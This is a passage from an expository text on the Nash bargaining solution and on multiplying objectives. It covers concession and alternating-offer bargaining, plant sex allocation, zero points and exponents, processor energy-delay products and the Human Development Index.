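1. If u = v, every other pair has a total of at most 2u. Two numbers with a given total have the largest product when they are equal, so no other pair has a higher product.
2. If u is larger than v, then v must be as high as it can go. Otherwise, mixing in a little of an option with a higher second gain would raise the minimum. Every other pair therefore has a second gain of at most v and a total of at most u + v. Lowering the smaller number while keeping the total fixed moves the two further apart and reduces their product, so again no other pair has a higher one. The same argument works if v is the larger number.

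Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, required any acceptable outcome to satisfy a version of this agreement that replaces the highest minimum with equal rescaled gains. Matveenko, in *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights*, proves that when the frontier is smooth, the point with the highest product is the only one that meets this condition, for any number of people.

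With three or more people, maximizing the smallest rescaled gain isn't enough to choose a single point, so the rescaled gains must also be equal. Otherwise, one person whose scores were always tiny could set the minimum, and almost any division among the others would be acceptable.

In the barter, the rescaling divides Bill's gains by 12 and Jack's by 5, so Nash's deal scores 1 for each of them. If Bill keeps the ball, the scores are 1.17 and 0.8, which have a lower total and a lower minimum.

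This is a good argument for someone who cares about both the total and the minimum but can't compare one person's gains with another's, but it is much weaker for someone who can. If a unit of utility means the same for Bill and Jack, the total for 14 and 4 is higher than for 12 and 5, even if it isn't higher on another scale. The scale in Shapley's condition also comes from the outcome, so it isn't independent evidence of how much each person's gains are worth.

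This argument again assumes symmetry, because both the total and the minimum treat the two people's rescaled gains alike. Matveenko shows that if the exponents are unequal, the weights for the total have to differ from the weights that make the gains equal. With an exponent of 2 on the first person's gains, for example, the product is highest at (7.07, 50). The scores x/7.07 and y/50 are equal there, but the weighted total that is highest at that point is 2x/7.07 + y/50.

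### Exaggerating one's preferences

Moulin's practical reason for ignoring the scale of people's utilities is that people could otherwise gain by misreporting it. Suppose ten people share a radio. Six like only the music station and four like only the news. Each person's utility is the share of the day when the radio plays their station.

Maximising the total means playing music all day, and maximising the minimum means playing each station for half the day. Maximising the product means giving 60 per cent of the day to music and 40 per cent to news, the same proportions as their fans.

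Suppose one news fan claims to enjoy the news four times as much as before. The total for a day of news rises from 4 to 7, compared with 6 for a day of music, so a group that maximises the total plays news all day. If the group maximises the minimum instead, the fan gets more news by claiming to enjoy it only a quarter as much, because equalising the lowest utilities then takes four hours of news for every hour of music. Neither claim changes which timetable has the highest product, because each multiplies every timetable's product by the same number.

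Maximising the product ignores exaggerated differences in enjoyment, but it ignores real ones too. Moulin considers this an advantage for subjective tastes, which nobody else can check, but not for every choice. If five boats are sinking and a rescuer can help only one, maximising the product leads to a lottery that gives each boat a chance in proportion to the number of people on it. Moulin finds it more compelling to help the fullest boat, which maximises the total.

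### The zero point

All of these arguments allow the unit to change but keep the zero fixed. Multiplying every speed by 8 leaves a speed of zero at zero, and Nash's rescaling leaves the no-deal outcome where it was. None of them determines what should count as zero.

The point with the highest product depends on where the zeros are set. If the client considers an accuracy score of 40 worthless, the gain in accuracy is y − 40, and the highest product is at 4.47 pages per hour with an accuracy of 80, instead of 5.77 pages per hour with 66.7. A weighted sum is highest at the same point wherever the zeros are, but unlike the product, it needs an exchange rate between the units. Moulin notes that, among formulas that treat everyone alike, only the sum is independent of each person's zero and only the product is independent of each person's unit.

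The argument from units also fails when values can be zero or negative. Any option with a speed of zero has a product of zero, however accurate it is, so all such options tie. Weymark and Tsui prove that if zeros are allowed, no continuous ranking can both be independent of units and always rank an option higher when one objective improves and the other stays the same.

Suppose Bill and Jack can lose as well as gain, so values can be negative. Weymark and Tsui prove that a ranking of outcomes must then depend on only one of the two people if it is continuous, doesn't change when either person's unit changes, and puts one outcome above another whenever both people prefer it. Nebel gives a simpler proof, which starts by comparing outcomes with (0, 0).

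Changing the two units can turn any combination of a gain for Bill and a loss for Jack into any other. So if a gain of 1 for Bill and a loss of 1 for Jack is better than (0, 0), so is a gain of 0.001 for Bill and a loss of 1,000 for Jack, and no loss to Jack could outweigh even the smallest gain for Bill.

The only way to avoid this, for both people, would be to rank every combination of a gain and a loss below (0, 0). Nebel shows that this is impossible:

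1. Any loss for one person with no change for the other would also be worse than (0, 0), because some combination of a gain and a smaller loss is better for both people, and that combination is itself worse than (0, 0).
2. By continuity, a small enough loss for Bill alone is better than a loss of 1 for Jack alone. An even smaller loss for Jack alone is better than that loss for Bill.
3. But changing Jack's unit turns the loss of 1 into the smaller loss without affecting Bill's. Since Bill's loss ranked above the first of these, it must also rank above the second, which contradicts step 2.

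The zero point for each objective therefore has to be low enough that every option worth considering scores above it. In bargaining, the outcome without a deal is a natural choice, since neither side has to accept less. The translator's client has no such outcome, so the client has to decide which speed and which accuracy count as zero.

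## Can bargaining or competition reach the product's point when nobody multiplies?

Suppose Ana and Ben are negotiating a deal that gives Ana a gain of x and Ben a gain of 100 − x². This is the translator's frontier with two people's utilities on the axes, and both get zero if they fail to agree. Nash's axioms imply the deal (5.77, 66.7), but they don't describe how to reach it. Ana and Ben can get there by haggling, without calculating any products. Natural selection can also reach the same point.

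### Who should give way?

In 1930 the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed a rule for negotiations between employers and unions. Each side works out what share of its own demand it would lose by accepting the other's latest proposal. The side that would lose the smaller share has less reason to hold out, so it makes the next concession.

Suppose Ana proposes (9, 19) and Ben proposes (2, 96). If Ana accepted Ben's proposal, she would get 2 instead of 9, a loss of 78 per cent. Ben would lose 80 per cent by accepting Ana's, so Ana has to give way. She can make a new proposal instead of accepting (2, 96), but it has to concede enough that Ben becomes the one with less to lose.

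| Ana's proposal | Product | Ben's proposal | Product | Ana would lose | Ben would lose | Next to concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 19) | 171 | (2, 96) | 192 | 78% | 80% | Ana |
| (8, 36) | 288 | (2, 96) | 192 | 75% | 63% | Ben |
| (8, 36) | 288 | (4, 84) | 336 | 50% | 57% | Ana |
| (7, 51) | 357 | (4, 84) | 336 | 43% | 39% | Ben |
| (7, 51) | 357 | (5, 75) | 375 | 29% | 32% | Ana |
| (6, 64) | 384 | (5, 75) | 375 | 17% | 15% | Ben |

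In every row, and in general, the person whose proposal has the smaller product gives way. Let Ana propose (x₁, y₁) and Ben propose (x₂, y₂).

1. Ana would lose a share (x₁ − x₂)/x₁, which is 1 − x₂/x₁. Ben would lose 1 − y₁/y₂.
2. Ana's share is the smaller one if x₂/x₁ is greater than y₁/y₂.
3. Multiplying both sides by x₁y₂ turns this into x₂y₂ > x₁y₁.

To make Ben the one who must concede next, Ana therefore has to propose a deal with a higher product than his, and he then has to do the same to her. *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games* (Harsanyi, 1956) showed that Zeuthen's rule leads to Nash's solution. *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) gives the short proof above for software agents that negotiate over a finite list of deals.

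The share each person would lose is also the highest risk of failure they would accept. If Ana insists on 9 and Ben walks out with probability p, she can expect 9(1 − p). That is more than a certain 2 as long as p is below 7/9, or 78 per cent, which is the share she would lose.

It is less clear why the person who tolerates less risk should concede. Harsanyi derived this from further assumptions, including that both sides follow the same rules of behaviour. Schelling (1958), in *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in the Theory of Cooperative Games*, argues that rational expectations can't justify a symmetric solution. Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, calls Zeuthen's principle "ad hoc" and "obsolete", because later models work without it.

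Even people who accept the rule may be tempted to break it at the last step. If Ana and Ben would lose equal shares, the rule requires both to concede. Endriss points out that when one more concession would bring agreement, either of them could do better by refusing to concede while the other does. If neither concedes, both get nothing.

*Outside options and confidence in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining* (Dias and Vetschera, 2019) changes another unrealistic feature of the original model, in which each side expects its proposal either to become the final deal or to end the talks. In the new model, each side expects a compromise, and a more confident negotiator expects it to be closer to their own proposal. If both utility functions are concave, the process leads to the highest value of a weighted product, and the ratio of the exponents is the ratio of the two sides' confidence. If Ana is twice as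 confident as Ben, they end up at the highest value of x²y, which is at (7.07, 50), and she gains from her confidence even if she has no good reason for it.

### Taking turns to make offers

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) drops the rule about who concedes and relies instead on the players' preference for reaching a deal sooner. Ana makes an offer. If Ben rejects it, he makes one in the next round, and they alternate until someone accepts. Suppose both have a discount factor of 0.9, so a gain one round later is worth 0.9 times as much as the same gain now.

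Ana wants to offer Ben just enough to make him accept. Call her offer (x₁, y₁), and call the offer he would make in the next round (x₂, y₂). Ben is indifferent between accepting and waiting if

y₁ = 0.9y₂

and when it is Ben's turn, Ana is indifferent if

x₂ = 0.9x₁

The two offers have the same product, because x₁y₁ = x₁ × 0.9y₂ = x₂y₂. The product rises to a single peak along this frontier and then falls, so two different offers with equal products must lie on opposite sides of the peak.

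Substituting the frontier into the first condition gives 100 − x₁² = 0.9(100 − 0.81x₁²), so x₁² is 36.9. Ana offers (6.07, 63.1) and Ben would offer (5.47, 70.1). The product is about 383 at both points. Ben accepts Ana's offer immediately, so she gains a little from going first.

| Discount factor per round | Ana's offer | Ben's offer | Product of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (7.56, 42.9) | (3.78, 85.7) | 324.0 |
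| 0.9 | (6.07, 63.1) | (5.47, 70.1) | 383.3 |
| 0.99 | (5.80, 66.3) | (5.74, 67.0) | 384.9 |

Shorter rounds bring the discount factor closer to 1. The offers then converge on (5.77, 66.7) from both sides, and the advantage of going first disappears.

So far this shows only that the two offers are consistent with each other. Ana has no reason to believe a threat by Ben to reject anything below 80 if he would rather accept 63.1 than wait. Rubinstein considers only plans that each person would still want to carry out at every stage, whatever has happened before. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives a proof by Shaked and Sutton that only one outcome can result from such plans. To apply the proof to these numbers, let m be the least Ana could get when she goes first, and M the most Ben could get when he goes first.

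1. Ben can't hope for more than M in the next round, so he accepts anything above 0.9M now. Ana can therefore push him down to about 0.9M, which means that 100 − m² is at most 0.9M.
2. When Ben goes first, Ana can reject his offer and get at least m a round later. He has to leave her at least 0.9m, so M is at most 100 − 0.81m².
3. Together these give 100 − m² ≤ 90 − 0.729m², so m² is at least 36.9 and m is at least 6.07.

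Exchanging "least" and "most" in the argument shows that Ana can't get more than 6.07 either.

### When one side is less patient

Suppose Ben's discount factor is only 0.81. Since 0.81 is 0.9², one round costs him as large a share of his gain as two rounds would cost Ana. The conditions are now y₁ = 0.81y₂ and x₂ = 0.9x₁, which give

x₁²y₁ = x₁² × 0.81y₂ = (0.9x₁)²y₂ = x₂²y₂

The two offers now have equal values of x²y instead of equal products. Ana's exponent is twice Ben's because she loses value half as fast. The offers are (7.43, 44.8) and (6.69, 55.2), and they approach (7.07, 50) as the rounds get shorter.

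More generally, Binmore and his co-authors show that the exponents are 1/ρ₁ and 1/ρ₂, where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two people's discount rates, the rates at which a gain loses value per unit of time. If the two are dividing a fixed sum and care only about the amount and the delay, their shares are in the ratio 1/ρ₁ to 1/ρ₂.

But the exponents depend on how we write down each person's preferences. If we replace x with x² and Ana's discount factor of 0.9 with 0.81, she still ranks every combination of deal and date the same way. She and Ben now have the same discount factor, and the outcome maximises the ordinary product of x² and y. So when impatience drives the bargaining, Ana's exponent has meaning only relative to the scale we use for her gains.

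### Risk of breakdown instead of impatience

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compare impatience with another reason to settle, the risk that talks break down for good after a rejected offer. Suppose Ana and Ben don't mind waiting, but each rejection carries a 10 per cent chance of a breakdown that leaves them both with nothing. They then make the same offers as they did with a discount factor of 0.9.

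But the exponents are now equal no matter how patient each person is, because a breakdown affects both people at once. The utilities also have to describe attitudes to risk, as Nash's do, instead of attitudes to delay.

The zero point is now what each person gets if bargaining breaks down. If Ben would get 40, the offers approach (4.47, 80), the same point as when the translator's client counted an accuracy of 40 as worthless.

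The outcome depends on whether Ben gets the 40 when bargaining breaks down or by choosing to leave. Suppose impatience is the only pressure, and Ben can leave for a payoff of 40 whenever he rejects an offer. He can already get about 66.7 by staying, so his threat to leave isn't credible and doesn't change the outcome. An outside option of 80 would get him exactly 80. Binmore and colleagues (1989) note that economists who model wage negotiations often use the outside option as the zero point, a practice this result doesn't support.

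Impatience and the risk of breakdown can operate together. If breakdowns happen at a rate of λ, the exponents are 1/(λ + ρ₁) and 1/(λ + ρ₂). With discount rates of 1 per cent for Ana and 2 per cent for Ben, and no risk of breakdown, the exponents are in the ratio 2 to 1. A breakdown rate of 10 per cent changes that to 12 to 11, because Ana's greater patience matters much less when the talks probably won't last long.

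### Pollen and seeds

Natural selection involves no offers. Many plants are hermaphrodites, which produce both pollen and seeds. In 1979 the biologist Eric Charnov modelled a plant that puts a share r of its resources into pollen and the rest into seeds. Its male success is r^b and its female success is 1 − r. When b is below 1, each extra unit of pollen adds less to male success than the one before. This example uses b = 0.5.

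Each seed has only one father, so the value of a plant's pollen depends on how much the other plants produce. *Paternal Inheritance of Mitochondrial DNA May Lead to Dioecy in Conifers* (2024) derives the consequence for a large, well-mixed population. A rare mutant's success is the number of seeds it produces plus the number it fathers on other plants, and its share of the fathering is in proportion to its pollen. If m and f are the mutant's male and female values, and M and F are those of an ordinary plant, the mutant's success is proportional to

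m/M + f/F

An ordinary plant scores 1 + 1 = 2, so any mutant that scores more than 2 spreads.

| Ordinary plants' r | Mutant's r | Mutant's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 2.15 |
| 0.2 | 1/3 | 2.12 |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 1.97 |
| 1/3 | 0.2 | 1.97 |

Plants with r = 1/3 can invade both of the other populations, and neither of the other types can invade theirs. The product r^0.5 × (1 − r) is also highest at 1/3. These results are connected because the score is a weighted sum in which ordinary plants get 1 from each term, for a total of 2. If no mutant scores higher than 2, the earlier comparison of geometric and arithmetic means shows that no available allocation has a higher product than that of the ordinary plants.

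This is the translator's frontier in different units. If we multiply male success by 10 and female success by 100, we get y = 100 − x², and r = 1/3 becomes the point (5.77, 66.7).

The high product does not benefit the population, because if there is already enough pollen, plants with r = 0.2 produce more seeds in total than plants with r = 1/3. But a mutant that makes more pollen fathers more than its share of those seeds, so its type takes over.

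Charnov's curves are open to dispute. Burd (2024), in *Why the Shaw–Mohler equation works and when it doesn't*, points out that every offspring has one mother and one father, so total male success must equal total female success. At r = 1/3, the curves give 0.58 for male success and 0.67 for female success. The two are equal at the stable allocation only if b = 1, which gives r = ½. The formula r = b/(1 + b) is still correct if the curves describe amounts of pollen and eggs, but then the diminishing returns need a new explanation. Moving the exponent to the female side would change the answer from 1/3 to 2/3.

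Measuring the curve is also difficult. *Gain Curves, Reproductive Efficiency, and Sex Allocation* (Burd, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Aljiboury and Friedman removed male flower branches from ragweed plants and used paternity tests to count the seeds each plant fathered. The curve in their graph has an exponent of 0.34, although they report 0.85 for the same data. If female success is proportional to investment, Charnov's formula gives r = 0.25 for the first exponent and 0.46 for the second. The argument for the product still holds despite these objections, because it applies to any two curves that enter the competition in this way, but its numerical predictions are accurate only if the curves are.

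### Why percentages lead to a product

All three processes depend on proportions. Zeuthen's bargainers compare the shares of their demands that they would lose by conceding. In Rubinstein's model, each round of waiting takes a percentage of each person's gain. A mutant plant's pollen counts relative to other plants' pollen. As the offers get closer together, or the mutants become more like ordinary plants, the comparison approaches one between dx/x and dy/y. Neither side has an advantage when these are equal in size, which happens where the elasticity of the frontier is −1.

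The same comparison appears if Ana and Ben each make a single demand at the same moment, and both get nothing if the demands are incompatible. When they know the frontier exactly, every deal on it is an equilibrium, since neither can ask for more without losing everything. Nash showed in 1953 that a little uncertainty about the frontier changes this. Ana gains by raising her demand by one per cent if that lowers the chance of agreement by less than one per cent, and the same is true of Ben. At an equilibrium, the two percentages are equal for both of them, and as the uncertainty shrinks, their demands approach the deal with the highest product. Kamijo (2023), in *A note on the risk dominance of the Nash demand game*, gets the same result without uncertainty about the frontier, by assuming that each person is unsure which of two equilibria the other has in mind.

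The result is very different when each round of waiting costs a fixed amount. Suppose two people are dividing £100, and each round costs one of them £1 and the other £2. Rubinstein proves that the person with the lower cost gets the whole £100 if they make the first offer. If the person with the higher cost makes the first offer, they get only £1. The £1 difference in waiting costs decides almost the whole split, whereas a small difference in discount factors would move it only a little.

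### Where else the result fails

The shape of the frontier affects the three processes differently. The hurried translator's frontier, y = (10 − x)², curves inward on ordinary axes but outward on logarithmic ones, which is enough for alternating offers to land near the product's point. With a discount factor of 0.9, the offers are (3.51, 42.1) and (3.16, 46.8), on either side of that point at (3.33, 44.4). For plants with the same frontier, the product's point isn't stable. A mutant that put everything into pollen would be at (10, 0) and score 10/3.33, or 3, so it would spread. Having the highest product is necessary but not sufficient for an allocation to be stable.

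Zeuthen's bargainers can get stuck if the product has more than one peak. With the machine translation tool, Ana might propose (11.55, 33.3) and Ben (5.77, 66.7). Each would lose half by accepting the other's proposal, and a small concession from either proposal would lower its product. Dias and Vetschera warn that negotiators who look only at small changes can miss the best deal this way.

With a third person, bargaining may not single out one split. Binmore and colleagues describe an example by Shaked in which three people take turns proposing how to split a pie, and everyone has to agree. If the discount factor is at least ½, any split can be an equilibrium. Suppose someone asks for more than the expected share. Everyone then expects a person who was offered less than half to get the whole pie in the next round. That person prefers to wait, so the proposal fails.

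Indivisible units can have a similar effect with only two people. If they divide a dollar in whole cents and both discount factors are above 0.99, waiting a round costs less than a cent, and again any split can be an equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues think this matters only if people are more sensitive to such small costs of delay than to differences of a cent.

The outcome can also depend on what the two sides do before they agree. Rubinstein's bargainers just wait, but a union can strike or keep working while the talks go on. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995), the payoffs in each round without a deal depend on choices like these. If the two sides are patient enough, there can be many equilibria, including some in which fully informed, rational people waste time before they agree.

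All of these models assume that people know each other's payoffs. Usher (2010), in *Three Papers on Bargaining*, thinks the models' assumptions are so far from real bargaining that we should be less confident people will reach a deal. He notes that nobody in the concession models is truly stubborn, although a person who won't move can usually force the other to back down. He also argues that an even split may be the only workable rule for people who don't know each other's utilities.

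### What people do in a laboratory

If two equally patient people divide a sum of money and value each pound equally, the product is highest at an even split. Many people would choose that anyway because it seems fair, so an experiment that finds even splits provides little evidence for Rubinstein's theory. Unequal discount factors make a better test. With factors of 0.9 and 0.81, for example, the theory predicts that the more patient person will get about 70 per cent if they make the first offer.

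*An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* has players with unequal discount factors bargain repeatedly. It finds that learning, rationality and fairness all affect the outcome. The players' opening proposals depended on their earlier experience. A model in which people make short-sighted adjustments predicted fairly well whether an opening proposal would be above or below the previous period's final agreement. To explain the size of these changes, the model also needed to include a tendency to reject unequal offers.

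That tendency makes it hard to predict a deal by multiplying two amounts of money, because a player who would rather get nothing than a small share doesn't value money in the way the calculation assumes. The theory could still be right about the players' utilities, but the experimenter would have to measure how much each player dislikes an unfair deal before calculating the product.

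## What must be settled before two objectives are multiplied?

A client who multiplies speed by accuracy doesn't have to choose units, but still has to decide what counts as zero on each scale and how large the exponents should be. These choices matter just as much. If lower numbers are better on both scales, there is a further problem, because the smallest product is often at one end of the frontier.

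### What counts as zero

If accuracy counts only above 40, the client maximises x(60 − x²) and gets (4.47, 80) instead of (5.77, 66.7). More generally, if accuracy counts only above z, maximising the product gives an accuracy of (200 + z)/3, so raising z by three points raises the chosen accuracy by one.

| Accuracy that counts as zero | Pages per hour | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −200 | 10 | 0 |
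| −100 | 8.16 | 33.3 |
| 0 | 5.77 | 66.7 |
| 40 | 4.47 | 80 |
| 70 | 3.16 | 90 |
| 97 | 1 | 99 |

Moving this zero alone lets the client select any point on the frontier except (0, 100). The zero matters as much as the weights in a sum, but is easier to overlook because most scales already have one.

When accuracy is at its zero, the product is zero at every speed, so working faster doesn't help. This suggests setting the zero at the level of accuracy where the client would stop caring about speed. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, for example, someone who guesses scores about 25 per cent, so as a measure of knowledge the test should have its zero at 25 per cent.

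Setting both zeros far too low makes maximizing the product nearly the same as maximizing the sum. If the client adds 1,000 to each objective, the product becomes xy + 1,000(x + y) + 1,000,000, and the middle term outweighs the first. The product is then largest at 0.55 pages per hour, close to the 0.5 at which x + y is largest.

### Fallbacks and threats

In bargaining, each side's zero is the utility it gets without a deal. Adding 1,000 to all of Ana's utilities, including the one for no deal, doesn't affect the outcome, because her gain is her utility from the deal minus her utility without one.

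Nash's theory allows adding a constant once to the value of every complete outcome, which doesn't change which trades are acceptable. *Scale invariance versus translation variance in Nash bargaining problem* (2011) argues that constants can't be added at all, but its example adds them to each item. In the example, a bike is worth 8 to someone and a book is worth 2. Multiplying both by 5 keeps the bike at four times the value of the book, but adding 1,000 makes them almost equal. Adding a constant to each item can also change which trades are acceptable. The bike's owner would refuse to swap it for three books, which are worth 6. With 5 added to every item, the bike is worth 13 and the three books are worth 21, so the owner would accept, because the three books get the constant three times and the bike gets it once.

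So the result depends on which outcome counts as no deal, but not on the number assigned to that outcome. Both sides therefore have a reason to influence what happens if talks fail. For example, if a deal gives Ana x and Ben 100 − x², each unit that Ben adds to what he would get without a deal raises what he gets from the deal by a third of a unit, even though he never uses the fallback.

Ben can also gain by threatening to do damage. Suppose he can commit himself to a strike that would leave Ana at −3 and himself at −5. The product of their gains over that outcome is (x + 3)(105 − x²), which is highest at (5, 75). The threat works only if Ana believes it. Ben then gets about 8 more than he did without the threat, although he would lose 5 by carrying it out.

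*Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome* (Vartiainen, 2007) cites a 1978 model by Kalai and Rosenthal in which the two sides, each acting in their own interest, choose the no-deal outcome. If the arbitrator's rule is fixed and well behaved, the game has only one equilibrium outcome. The result may therefore be predictable, but it partly reflects who can make the better threat.

### When there is no natural fallback

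Vartiainen considers cases where nobody knows what would happen without a deal. He imagines two roommates in the only available flat in town, who have to agree on rules for cleaning, cooking, music and guests. If they fail to agree, they still have to live together and will settle into some pattern of behaviour. But several patterns may be possible, and the problem doesn't determine which one to use as the zero.

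His proposal is to choose the zero and the deal together. Among all pairs of feasible outcomes, take a solution s and a reference point r with the highest value of

(s₁ − r₁) × (s₂ − r₂)

where s is at least as good as r for both people.

Suppose the roommates could follow either of two good sets of rules, worth (2, 8) and (8, 2). They could also end up with the first roommate doing all the chores, worth (0, 2), or the second doing them all, worth (3, 0). They can draw lots among any of these.

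- If (3, 0) is the reference point, the highest product of gains is 12.25, at (6.5, 3.5).
- If (0, 2) is the reference point, the highest product is 16, at (4, 6).

Since 16 is the highest value for any pair of outcomes, the method selects (0, 2) as the reference point and (4, 6) as the solution.

Vartiainen proves that this is the only method that satisfies Nash's four conditions once they are rewritten to apply to the pair instead of the deal alone. Adding a constant to one person's utilities shifts s and r by the same amount, so the choice doesn't depend on the units or zeros of the utility scales.

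The solution depends on which bad outcomes are possible. If the roommates could rule out (0, 2), which neither wants, the solution would move from (4, 6) to (6.5, 3.5). The first roommate could also object that nobody has shown that (0, 2) would happen without an agreement. The axioms select a reference point, but they don't give the roommates a reason to expect it.

The translator's client would have a similar difficulty. The feasible set extends down to (0, 0), so the method uses that as the reference point and picks (5.77, 66.7). If the translator's software blocked any work scoring below 40, the reference point would be (0, 40) and the method would pick (4.47, 80), even though the client never wanted the blocked work.

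### Zeros that veto, and losses that multiply to a gain

It is reasonable to rank an option last for scoring zero on either objective if zero means the option is worthless. A translator who produces no pages is no use, however accurate. In other cases, the option ranks last because of how someone built the scale.

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has to deal with zeros when it measures inequality in schooling. It calculates the percentage by which the geometric mean of people's years of schooling falls below the arithmetic mean. A single person with no schooling would make the geometric mean zero and the measured inequality 100 per cent. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) therefore add one year to everyone's schooling before the calculation.

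The size of the addition matters. If one person has 8 years of schooling and another has none, the results are:

| Years added to each person | Measured inequality |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 78% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 25% |

An option that falls below the chosen zero on both objectives has two negative gains, and their product is positive. Suppose the client considers anything below 3 pages per hour or below 40 accuracy useless, and asks a program to maximise (x − 3)(y − 40). The best acceptable option is (5.58, 68.8), with a product of about 74. But (0, 0), which means no pages and zero accuracy, has a product of −3 × −40, or 120, so the program recommends it instead.

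If only one gain is negative, improving the other objective lowers the product. At 2 pages per hour, for example, raising the accuracy from 50 to 80 changes the product from −10 to −40. The client should therefore discard every option that falls below the zero point on either objective before multiplying.

### Exponents and double counting

After setting the zeros, the client must still choose exponents. Even equal exponents are a judgement, because they give a one per cent gain in either objective the same value, which the client may not want. The percentages also depend on the zeros. At (5, 75), one point of accuracy is 1.3 per cent of the score measured from 0 but 2.9 per cent of the score measured from 40.

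The effect of equal exponents also depends on how the client divides up the objectives. Suppose the client replaces accuracy with separate scores for grammar and vocabulary, and the two are always equal. The product of speed, grammar and vocabulary is then xy², which is largest at (4.47, 80). Splitting accuracy in two moves the choice exactly as far as declaring scores below 40 worthless. Kalai's example of Bill and his twin works the same way, with identical people instead of identical scores.

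The effect of adding scores to the product depends on how they change along the frontier. At the best point, the elasticities of the other factors with respect to speed must sum to −1. A vocabulary score that stays at 90 at every speed has an elasticity of zero and doesn't affect the choice. One that falls by the same percentage as grammar doubles the exponent on accuracy. Most correlated scores are between these two cases.

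A sum with equal weights has the same problem, since x + y + y counts accuracy twice. In either case, the client can decide how much accuracy matters as a whole before dividing it into parts. In the product, grammar and vocabulary would then each get an exponent of ½.

### Products of costs

Maximising the product of two quantities favours balance between them, but minimising it can favour extremes. Suppose a customer can get a parcel sooner by paying more, and the delay in days and the fee in pounds always add up to 10. The product is 25 at (5, 5), 9 at (1, 9) and zero at (0, 10), so it is lowest at the ends.

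*Scale invariance versus translation variance* uses a physical example to show why a product encourages equal division. Two boxes hold 10 kilograms of matter in total, and the gravitational force between them is proportional to the product of their masses. The force is strongest when each box holds 5 kilograms and vanishes when one box holds everything. The product therefore favors equal division only if it is maximized, since minimizing it would put all the matter in one box.

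The customer ends up at an extreme because reducing an objective that is already small is a large percentage improvement. Reducing the delay from 2 days to 1 halves it, while the fee rises by only an eighth, from £8 to £9. The trade looks better and better as the delay approaches zero.

One remedy is to turn the costs into gains. If the customer wouldn't accept a delay of more than 10 days or a fee above £10, each gain is 10 minus the cost, and the product of the gains is highest at (5, 5). But this requires a zero point for each cost, namely the worst acceptable value.

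Multiplying the costs themselves can also work, if each further one per cent cut in one cost raises the other by a larger percentage than the last. Suppose a chip designer can choose how long a task takes, and the energy it uses is

E = 1 + 4/D³

where D is the delay. Some energy is unavoidable, and speed gets more and more expensive.

| Delay D | Energy E | E × D | E × D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
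| 1.26 | 3 | 3.78 | 4.76 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 4.25 | 17 |

Suppose a design with delay D uses energy E = 1 + 4/D³. Then E × D equals D + 4/D², which is lowest at D = 2, while E × D² equals D² + 4/D, which is lowest at D = 1.26. Cutting the delay by one per cent raises the energy by about one per cent at the first point and about two per cent at the second.

The method also fails if the exponent is too large. E × D³ equals D³ + 4, which keeps falling as the delay approaches zero, so there is no best design. On this frontier, cutting delay by one per cent always raises energy by less than three per cent, so a designer willing to accept a three per cent increase for each such cut would keep reducing delay indefinitely.

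### Energy and delay in processors

Engineers use such products because comparing processors by energy alone is misleading. In a simple model, lowering the supply voltage by 10 per cent reduces the energy per operation by 19 per cent and makes each operation take about 11 per cent longer. A designer who cared only about energy would keep lowering the voltage for as long as the chip worked.

Gonzalez and Horowitz (1996) compared processors by energy × delay in *Energy Dissipation in General Purpose Microprocessors*. They found that pipelining, which starts one instruction before the previous one has finished, improved the product by a factor of about two. Issuing several instructions at once didn't improve it further, because the energy used by the extra circuitry offset the gain in speed.

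But the exponent of 1 on delay is a choice. Suppose a design change cuts delay by 10 per cent and raises energy use by 15 per cent. E × D rises by 3.5 per cent, while E × D² falls by about 7 per cent, so whether the change counts as an improvement depends on the exponent. In the simple model, changing the voltage doesn't affect E × D², so engineers can use it to compare two circuits without rewarding either for its voltage setting.

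Zyuban and Strenski (2002), in *Unified Methodology for Resolving Power-Performance Tradeoffs at the Microarchitectural and Circuit Levels*, treat the exponent as a designer's choice and call it the hardware intensity. It is the percentage of extra energy worth using to cut the delay by one per cent. Different parts of a processor can then use the same rate. In the example above, a hardware intensity of 1 gives D = 2 and an intensity of 2 gives D = 1.26.

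Researchers who design chips for neural networks still often report the energy–delay product. The Green500 list of supercomputers instead ranks machines by calculations per second per watt, or equivalently, calculations per joule. This measures energy alone, with an exponent of zero on delay, so being slow does not lower a machine's rank.

### The Human Development Index

UNDP's Human Development Index (HDI) is probably the best-known product of objectives in public policy. It combines health, education and income into one score for each country. Until 2010 it was the arithmetic mean of three component indices, so a gain in one could offset an equal loss in another, no matter how low the other already was. In 2010 UNDP switched to the geometric mean, the cube root of the three indices' product.

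Each component needs a zero point. UNDP subtracts a fixed minimum from a country's figure and divides the result by the difference between a fixed maximum and that minimum.

| Measure | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth (years) | 20 | 85 |
| Expected years of schooling | 0 | 18 |
| Mean years of schooling among adults | 0 | 15 |
| National income per person | $100 | $75,000 |

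The technical notes call the minimums "natural zeros" and give a reason for each. No country in the twentieth century had a life expectancy below 20, and societies can exist without formal education. The minimum income is low because official figures miss much of what people in very poor economies produce for themselves.

These reasons are sensible, but other zeros would also be defensible and could change the ranking. Suppose two countries have equal schooling. One has a life expectancy of 60 and an income of $20,000, and the other has 70 and $8,000. The second country has the higher HDI if the minimum life expectancy is set at 20 years, but the first does if it is set at zero. The maximum life expectancy is less important, because changing it multiplies every country's health index by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged.

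UNDP averages the two measures of schooling before multiplying, so education is one of three factors in the Human Development Index (HDI). In UNDP's worked example for Benin, the indices are 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income, and the HDI is 0.515. If the two schooling measures were separate factors in a geometric mean of four, education would have half of the total exponent and Benin would score 0.454.

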